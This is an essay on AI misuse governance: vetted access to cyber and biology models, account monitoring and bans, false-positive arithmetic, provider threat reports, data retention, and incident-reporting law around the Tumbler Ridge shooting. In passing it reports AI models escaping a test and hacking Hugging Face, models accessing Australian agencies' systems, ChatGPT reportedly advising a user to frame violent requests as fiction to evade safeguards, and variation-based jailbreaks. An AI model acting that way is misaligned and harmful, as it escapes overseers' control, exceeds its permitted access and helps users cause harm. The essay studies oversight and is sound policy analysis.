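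Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University and chief product officer of an AI security company, said that almost nobody in his industry believed there was a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He said that if the administration wanted to beat China, the action was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". Because the government didn't publish its evidence, outsiders couldn't check whether it knew of something worse.

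On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5, which the company had presented as the safer version, stayed offline. This is consistent with vetted access, because only a few known organisations would use Mythos, whereas Fable was open to the public and relied on safeguards that the government thought a user could bypass.

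The same day, OpenAI announced that the administration had asked it to restrict its new GPT-5.6 Sol model. Only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it at first. OpenAI described the model as better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and placed it below its own risk threshold. The company accepted the restriction as a temporary step but objected to such a process becoming the default. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order on government review of advanced models before release, but the order described developers' participation as voluntary.

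The restrictions on Anthropic ended on 30 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it no longer needed a licence to export the two models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. The restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol has also ended, and OpenAI now lists the model for general use with standard safeguards.

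The government kept some influence over who gets new models first. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest ones. The report relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) linked the change to Gold Eagle, a government programme in which participation is voluntary, according to the White House.

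### Where access stands in December 2026

The public and vetted versions of Anthropic's best model now differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.2 is for general use and Mythos 5.2 is for vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Since October, members of Project Glasswing have been moving to the Specialized Access tier, for which Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

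Anyone with a suitable OpenAI account can use GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards, but only organisations with Daybreak Red can use it with fewer refusals for security work. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber model requires a further approval. Customers can't get access to Daybreak simply by signing a contract or paying more.

### How much experts gain

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026), a biology benchmark, gives an idea of how many refusals vetted access could remove. It tested 52 models on 542 questions written by specialists. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious model, refused 96.4% of the risky questions but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. The harmless questions it refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects, so virologists would encounter such refusals more often than other users.

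The provider would do better to fix those refusals by correcting the filter than by vetting users, because the questions are harmless whoever asks them. Vetted access matters more for a middle group of 149 questions, on subjects such as general methods of virus engineering, which have legitimate uses but could also be misused. Marshall and colleagues recommend that models answer these for verified researchers whose institutions supervise them. They would withhold answers to the 249 highest-risk questions from almost everyone, including most verified scientists.

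Approved users still get some refusals. Anthropic warns that its filters may continue to block permitted security work, and approval for cybersecurity does not change the biology safeguards.

The safety benefit of vetting also depends on what other providers do. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 risky questions. Someone who fails one company's vetting could use that model instead, although the benchmark didn't measure whether its answers were correct or useful.

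### Borrowed accounts and hidden intentions

Marshall and colleagues list several obstacles to verifying researchers: researchers may share their credentials, impostors may fake them, institutions vary in how well they supervise their staff, and a confirmed identity doesn't reveal intent. They conclude that vetted access in biology needs more work before it is practical and robust.

Sharing is the easiest of these to limit. A hardware key is harder to lend than a password, and a cap on users discourages a firm from handing out access freely. But neither measure prevents an approved employee from running a friend's request and forwarding the answer.

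A provider can learn little about an applicant's motive from evidence of their profession. An offensive security certificate shows that its holder can break into systems, but a skilled criminal can do that too. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves every test in advance. This confirmation is more informative than a job title, though the provider still relies on the applicant's word that each later test was approved.

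Vetted users have something to lose, because the provider knows who employs them and their access is valuable. That could deter a professional from casual misuse, but it would matter less to a spy whose employer wants the attack. Providers therefore keep monitoring users after approving them, and Anthropic by default requires members of its programme to let it retain their data for this purpose.

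### Countries and companies left off the list

Project Glasswing's June expansion reached organisations in more than fifteen countries, but most countries were left out. When Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 later that month, it did so only for a set of US organisations. A power company outside the US that wants the Specialized Access tier now has to accept the US government's involvement in the decision. Attackers work across borders, and a flaw in widely used software can harm a hospital in a country where no defender has the model.

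Local credentials cause a similar problem in biology. A competent researcher may live in a country that doesn't issue the certification a provider asks for. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* suggests working with regional authorities and approving these researchers by hand in the meantime, which would be fairer but slower.

Early access is also commercially valuable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access could find flaws that its competitors can't, so whoever chooses which organisations get access influences the market as well as public safety.

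Moving the decision to the government didn't make it more transparent. OpenAI didn't immediately name the roughly 20 customers approved for GPT-5.6 Sol. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was choosing company by company without a law, a process or oversight, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described uncertainty about the "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies advanced models before their public release. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

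The companies' own programmes now do better on this point. Anthropic publishes the evidence it requires and its target times for most decisions, and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. Unlike a company left off the government's list in June, an applicant can at least see which document is missing.

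## Monitoring of use and action against accounts

Identity checks and vetting mostly happen before a user gets access. To deal with misuse after that, a provider has to record users' requests, search the records for signs of misuse, and decide what to do about the accounts involved.

### From log entry to ban

The provider first records requests and answers, along with details such as the time and network address. How long it keeps the text depends on the product and the customer's contract. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep a session for up to two years if its automated systems flag it, even for a customer whose data it has otherwise agreed not to store.

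Software then searches for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Hash matching makes few mistakes but finds only material already catalogued. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026. About five in six came from hash matching, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images.

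The provider also looks for other accounts linked to the flagged activity. Accounts that share a payment method or send identical requests at coordinated times probably have the same operator.

A person then reviews the case. At OpenAI, trained staff read the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and look at how the user has behaved over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review, or conclude that the user broke the rules. Providers restrict reviewers' access because the text is private. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, requires reviewers to use secure workstations and get a team manager's approval.

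OpenAI typically responds to violations in ChatGPT by warning the user or blocking the answer, and bans accounts only for egregious behaviour. When it bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It decides separately whether to tell the police, and the threshold for doing so is higher.

Banned users can appeal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, up from about 4% in the second half of 2024, for which Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. These percentages don't measure the share of bans that were mistaken, because some wrongly banned users never appeal, and someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban.

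### What a pattern reveals

Like the two questions about a car's ignition, some prompts look harmless on their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any business might send such a prompt. But when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability, someone is probably collecting the answers to train another model.

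Repetition can also expose an attempt to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a type of jailbreak in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A single failed attempt could be an honest user's clumsy question, but hundreds in a row are unlikely to be innocent.

A model sometimes can't tell from a conversation that it is taking part in a fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 real people. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. The deception wasn't visible in any single exchange,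 but investigators could see it once they looked at the whole operation.

Evidence that a user may become violent can be spread over weeks. The user might hint at wanting to hurt someone and much later ask a question that seems ordinary. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In the company's own tests of difficult cases, ChatGPT's rate of safe responses improved by 52% where the danger was to other people. The summaries change how ChatGPT answers, but earlier warning signs are relevant to decisions about accounts for the same reason.

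A longer record can also clear a user of suspicion. A detailed description of a shooting looks less alarming to a reviewer who can see that the user has spent three months writing a crime novel.

### Why most alarms about rare crimes are false

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, about as many as OpenAI reports, and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 12,000 people, is planning serious violence. If an automatic detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 10,800 people who are planning violence and about 1.2 million who are not. These rates are hypothetical, but any search for a rare crime runs into this problem of false positives.

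The detector finds 10,800 of the 12,000 planners. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent users, which is about 1.2 million people. Fewer than 1 in 100 flags is correct because innocent users far outnumber planners. A provider that banned everyone flagged would ban about 111 innocent people for each planner.

Suppose that reviewers examine every flag in context, confirming 90% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones. A second team then reviews the flags that remain, with the same error rates.

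| Stage (all rates hypothetical) | Planners flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic detector | 10,800 | About 1,200,000 | 0.9% |
| After first review | 9,720 | About 12,000 | 45% |
| After second review | 8,748 | About 120 | 99% |

Review makes the flags far more reliable, but each stage also discards some true cases, so the provider ends up missing 3,252 planners instead of 1,200. Review is also expensive. If a first review takes five minutes, 1.2 million flags take about 100,000 hours, which would occupy some 2,500 full-time reviewers every week.

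The last row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the two teams' mistakes are unrelated. A conversation that misled the first reviewer may well mislead the second. Reviewers who know that nearly all flags are false may also start to dismiss them too quickly.

The provider could instead make the detector stricter, but a stricter detector normally also catches fewer planners. To catch 90% of planners and have half its flags be correct without review, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 111,000 innocent users.

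Common kinds of misuse are easier to handle. If 1 in 1,000 users were running a scam, about 47% of the users flagged by the same detector would be scammers, before any human review. A provider can therefore automate much of its action against fraud and spam, while rare and serious threats need human judgement. It also makes sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence, since a mistaken warning harms a user much less than a mistaken ban.

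### What providers have found

Providers publish some of their investigations as threat reports. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic said these campaigns broke its terms of service and its restrictions on access from China.

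The three campaigns produced over 16 million exchanges, with more than 13 million from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses and technical details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

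In a September 2026 report, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times February's total for all three companies. OpenAI reported a similar campaign against ChatGPT and linked more than 15,000 accounts to it, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

Other cases involve more familiar crimes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The operators advertised a fake dating service and used a chatbot to receive the men who responded. Human workers then used ChatGPT to write messages that pressed the victims for larger and larger payments. The scammers also used ChatGPT for office work, including daily reports on how much they expected to take from each victim. One user, who gave their occupation as "scammer",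 asked for tax advice.

Anthropic's September report also describes an espionage group, consistent with public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic found no such hacking on its more heavily safeguarded Fable and Mythos models, and all the cyber operations in the report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

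Influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them, have had mixed results. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reports that the company banned two groups of accounts, probably from China, in June 2026, and that one of them had produced comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake think tank with a website full of copied academic work. The campaign was elaborate but seems to have reached relatively few people.

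### What threat reports can't measure

These reports cover only misuse that the provider noticed, so they can't show how much it missed. They also aren't a random sample of what it noticed. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

Ban totals are also hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and almost eight times as many in the following six months. Misuse may have grown, detection may have improved, or the company may have gained more users. Networks of fake accounts probably explain part of the increase, because one operator can be responsible for thousands of bans.

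A provider usually sees only the part of a crime that passes through its service. OpenAI's evidence on the romance scam came mainly from the scammers' own messages. These suggested that the scammers were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI also found that AI-generated content alone didn't seem to decide whether an influence operation succeeded. Some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the popularity of the posting account seemed to matter more.

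A refusal or a ban does not necessarily stop the harm. An individual associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help.

Providers also have their own interests. In its February post, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported, and the companies it accused are its competitors. The findings may still be true, but outsiders can't check most of them because only Anthropic has the logs.

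### Banned users who come back

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, a human reviewed it, and the company banned it for violating its usage policy. The user later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the attacker had used a second account. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

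Organised groups plan for bans. Anthropic describes commercial resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account the company closes. One such network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests used to copy Claude with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that served Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

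Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts before it acts, so that it can ban the accounts together, but misuse may continue while it investigates. The company can also demand an identity check when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

Criminals may also use an honest customer's account. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers stole a company's API key and used it against other targets for about three weeks. Closing such an account stops the attacker but also cuts off the victim, so the provider has to work out which requests came from the attacker.

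### Activity spread over several providers

The dating-app studio used Claude for its invented people, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures. Each provider could see only how its own model was used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that offenders increasingly seemed to use several models. In one case, a likely Russian influence operation that had returned after earlier action was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators.

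Some users switch providers to avoid safeguards. Anthropic found a platform for life scientists, in regions it doesn't serve, whose developer had routed to a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. As with vetting, strictness at one provider may only move misuse to another unless the companies warn each other.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The forum's *Progress Update* describes the agreement as voluntary. The vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, so one company can learn of an attack before anyone tries it on its own models. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would also share information on Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to *The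 American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD.

Competition law may discourage companies from cooperating further, since rivals who agree on which customers to refuse could look like a cartel. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a proposed US bill meant to ensure that antitrust law doesn't deter legitimate cooperation on AI security. Sharing information also carries a risk for users. If companies exchanged lists of banned people and not just technical signs of an attack, an innocent person could lose access to all of them because of one provider's mistake.

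### Privacy and customers whose data is not kept

Monitoring means that a stranger may read what someone wrote in confidence. At the hypothetical rates above, reviewers would open the conversations of about 1.2 million innocent people each week. For the business data it must keep, Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to read conversations, and only in controlled circumstances, such as after an automatic flag. It records each access in a log that the reviewers can't change. These rules reduce the risk of casual snooping, but they don't prevent reviewers from reading flagged conversations.

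Many businesses can't accept even that, because strict rules limit who may see the legally privileged documents, bank records or drug-safety reports they handle. Providers have offered such customers zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store the text after answering. Automated checks still run, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that existing checks evaluate each interaction separately. The provider therefore misses patterns that appear only across several requests.

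Some offenders have exploited this gap. The platform for life scientists sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content from Anthropic. Some of the work aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. A classifier blocked those requests, but Anthropic was concerned enough to investigate further. It banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator returned within days. The platform's users also continued to reach Claude through partners that retained no data.

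On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, including for business customers that previously had zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI announced in August. That system leaves the text on the customer's machines, or stores it with OpenAI under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI can act on the alert, and the customer can choose to share the text to appeal.

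Anthropic followed in September with a similar design. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company developed it with more than 100 customers. The text can stay in the customer's cloud account, and automated systems analyse a rolling window of it and send alerts directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases, and promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready. Its November documentation still required 30 days' retention for the Fable and Mythos models unless Anthropic had expressly authorised an exception.

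Both designs keep the provider's employees from reading the text, but software that the provider wrote still has to read it. They also change who does the second stage of review. If serious misuse is rare, most alerts will be false, and OpenAI's staff will have to judge them from a category and a severity rating unless the customer shares more. A customer such as a bank is well placed to investigate an alert about a stolen key or a rogue employee. But if the customer is the wrongdoer, an alert that only the customer sees won't stop the misuse, so this approach depends on the provider vetting customers first.

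People with personal accounts don't get these protections. Anthropic's retention rule did not affect its consumer plans because the company already stored those conversations. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness therefore has less protection from the provider's reviewers than a bank that uses the same model to summarise contracts.

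## Notifying authorities of incidents and of dangerous users

A provider that finds something serious may need to notify someone outside the company, in one of two ways that people often confuse. It can report an incident, which means telling a regulator that an AI system failed or nearly failed, or make a police referral, which means telling the police about a user who seems likely to hurt someone.

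OpenAI has had to deal with both incidents and dangerous users. In July 2026 its own models escaped a test and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. A regulator would want to know how the test failed and whether other companies' tests could fail in the same way, and a report on this would hardly need to name anyone. But the Tumbler Ridge attacker was a ChatGPT user, and the question was whether OpenAI should have given the police her name. A police referral is useless without personal details, and a mistaken one can send armed officers to the home of someone who was only writing a story.

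### Seven choices in incident reporting

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system in terms of seven design choices.

| Choice | Options | Example from another industry |
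|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding companies accountable | Aviation runs separate systems for the two |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or outsiders; a regulator or another body | Farm workers, doctors and poison centres all report pesticide incidents |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most safety systems take no reports of rights violations |
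| How far the danger got | A flaw, exposure to the flaw, a near miss or actual harm | Nuclear power and aviation accept reports of flaws too |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes names from aviation reports |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | The US transport accident board investigates but can't regulate |

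The goal of an incident reporting system limits most of the other choices in its design. A pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake will keep quiet, so a system meant for learning needs a promise that people won't be punished for what they report, while one meant for accountability needs a regulator with the power to punish. Few systems achieve both goals, and Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both may need more than one system.

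A system meant for learning should also collect near misses, because they are much more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% minor or temporary harm, and 82% none. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records an hour after someone made a backup, nobody is hurt, but the next hospital may not have a backup. A rule that covers only deaths and injuries would not capture this warning sign. AI failures may not follow the same pattern, but the argument for collecting near misses doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

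The rule must also clearly define what companies have to report. When the US car safety regulator didn't make clear which documents about defects it wanted, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled cars for the problems the regulator had identified. A definition can also be too broad. A regulator that asks for every fault will get thousands of complaints about bad answers and may overlook the serious reports among them.

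### What reporting achieves in other industries

There is some evidence that mandatory reporting reduces harm. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study of state laws that made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies improved their security to avoid having to report. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

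The best-known voluntary reporting system is in American aviation. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s, some with information that no other source provided.

The US railway regulator copied this design, with NASA again collecting the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some of those later left because they thought the system ineffective. So confidentiality and a neutral operator aren't enough to get companies to take part if they see no benefit in it.

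AI may be more like rail than aviation. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Aviation's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which barely exist in AI companies. A close relationship between the regulator and the industry helped in aviation, but in AI it could give companies too much influence over the regulator.

Legal protection might persuade more people to report. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't demand the reports as evidence. More reports would help people learn from failures, but the protection could also make it harder for a victim to prove what went wrong.

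Wei and Heim treat voluntary channels as a supplement to mandatory reporting. For severe AI incidents, they suggest that the company file a short report soon after discovery and complete it after investigating. This would let the government respond quickly without forcing the company to guess at the cause.

### The rules in the EU, California, New York and China

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that rates AI companies on safety, signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within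 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents in the media and in research, and give users a clear way to report them. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty, phased in later, for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
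- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

New York's RAISE Act uses similar categories but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

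| Place | Who must report | To whom | First deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Developers of the largest models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
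| New York (from 2027) | Large developers of such models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China | Providers of generative AI services to the public | The internet regulator and other authorities | "Promptly", with no fixed number of days | Set by other laws; can include suspension of the service |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer in California has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, which may be the police. Fines in the EU and California differ far more than the deadlines. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

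China's rules require a provider that finds illegal content to remove it, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the matter. The same article requires providers to report users who misuse the service. The Future of Life Institute notes that the reporting duty isn't directly tied to catastrophic events. It could apply to a user's banned political speech but might not apply to a model that went out of control without producing illegal content.

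### Gaps in the law and in what companies disclose

California's SB 53 didn't cover the hack of Hugging Face, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is probably because three of the law's four categories of incident require death, injury or damage on a vast scale. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Lawmakers now want to review the law less than a year after it took effect, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Adding near misses and break-ins without injuries would bring the law closer to aviation practice.

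In another case, OpenAI's models accessed the systems of four Australian government agencies in June 2026. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the company's apology at the end of September, about three months later. That is far longer than any of the fixed deadlines in the table, although OpenAI may have told the agencies privately before naming them in public.

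Companies have disclosed little about how they would report an incident. In late 2025, before SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with the authorities if a model posed a serious risk that the company had not dealt with. Both statements concern a model's capabilities, so neither covers what happens after an accident.

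Some companies described their internal preparations instead. OpenAI told the institute that it could quickly withdraw a model worldwide and had done so when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies and at least one live emergency drill in the past year.

It is still hard to tell whether companies file the reports that the new laws require. California must publish anonymised summaries of the incidents it learns of, but only from January 2027. A low number of incidents in the first summary could mean that few serious incidents happened, that the law's definition of an incident excluded most of those that did, or that companies didn't report them.

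### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge attack

In June 2025, OpenAI flagged and banned the ChatGPT account of a young resident of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The company described the problem as "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The user's conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for technology policy.

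CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed its staff considered a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The company decided against it. O'Leary later explained that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which its threshold for referral required.

On 10 February 2026, more than seven months after the ban, the user shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School and died there, apparently by suicide. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports that more than two dozen people were wounded.

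The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. OpenAI also gave investigators the shooter's second account, which it had not noticed before the attack.

Later reports make the conversations sound much worse than OpenAI's first statements did. In September, *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised the attacker to present violent requests as fiction to get around its safeguards. *Mother Jones* didn't describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). A lawsuit against OpenAI in California alleges that ChatGPT helped with 3D-printing a high-capacity gun magazine, and that the attacker had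 played out the shooting dozens of times in her chats.

These allegations leave open whether the reviewers made a mistake in June 2025. If the worst conversations took place later or on the second account, the reviewers couldn't have read them. That would suggest a failure to catch the banned user's return and flag the new conversations, more than a bad decision about the police. If the reviewers did see detailed rehearsals of a school shooting, their decision is much harder to defend.

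In either case, the threshold itself was a problem, because a test for imminent planning is likely to miss a threat that develops slowly. Someone who fantasises about a shooting in June and carries one out in February may have no imminent plan in June. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, because the police would still have had to find grounds to act.

### What OpenAI and Canada changed

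O'Leary wrote to the Canadian government on 26 February 2026, after a meeting with ministers. Some months earlier, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer had to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to consider the danger imminent. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She did not say whether the company had applied them to accounts it had already closed. Doing so might have brought this account back to its attention before the attack.

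In the letter, OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the criteria its automated systems use to flag violence. It also promised that ChatGPT would direct people in distress to local sources of help.

OpenAI referred users to the police more than 200 times in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), but the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. The total doesn't show how many referrals concerned a real danger. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The report would be more useful if it gave the number of referrals that police found justified, though OpenAI would have to get that number from the police.

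Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on 10 June 2026. It would cover social media services and chatbots with more than a certain number of users. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Breaking the law could cost a company up to 5% of its worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026).

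A bill before the Parliament of Canada would require chatbot companies to disclose their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police about dangerous users, how many times they did so, and which forces they notified. It would not require them to notify the police. Companies would also have to give a new Digital Safety Commission the circumstances of each notification, but leave these out of the version they publish. Later regulations could add measures for users who express violent intentions, possibly including a duty to report them.

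British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill, though it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in early December 2026, and MediaPolicy.ca expected the committee to turn to amendments in the new year (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). If the bill passes, the government would still have to set up the commission and write many of the detailed rules.

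### Where to set the threshold for telling the police

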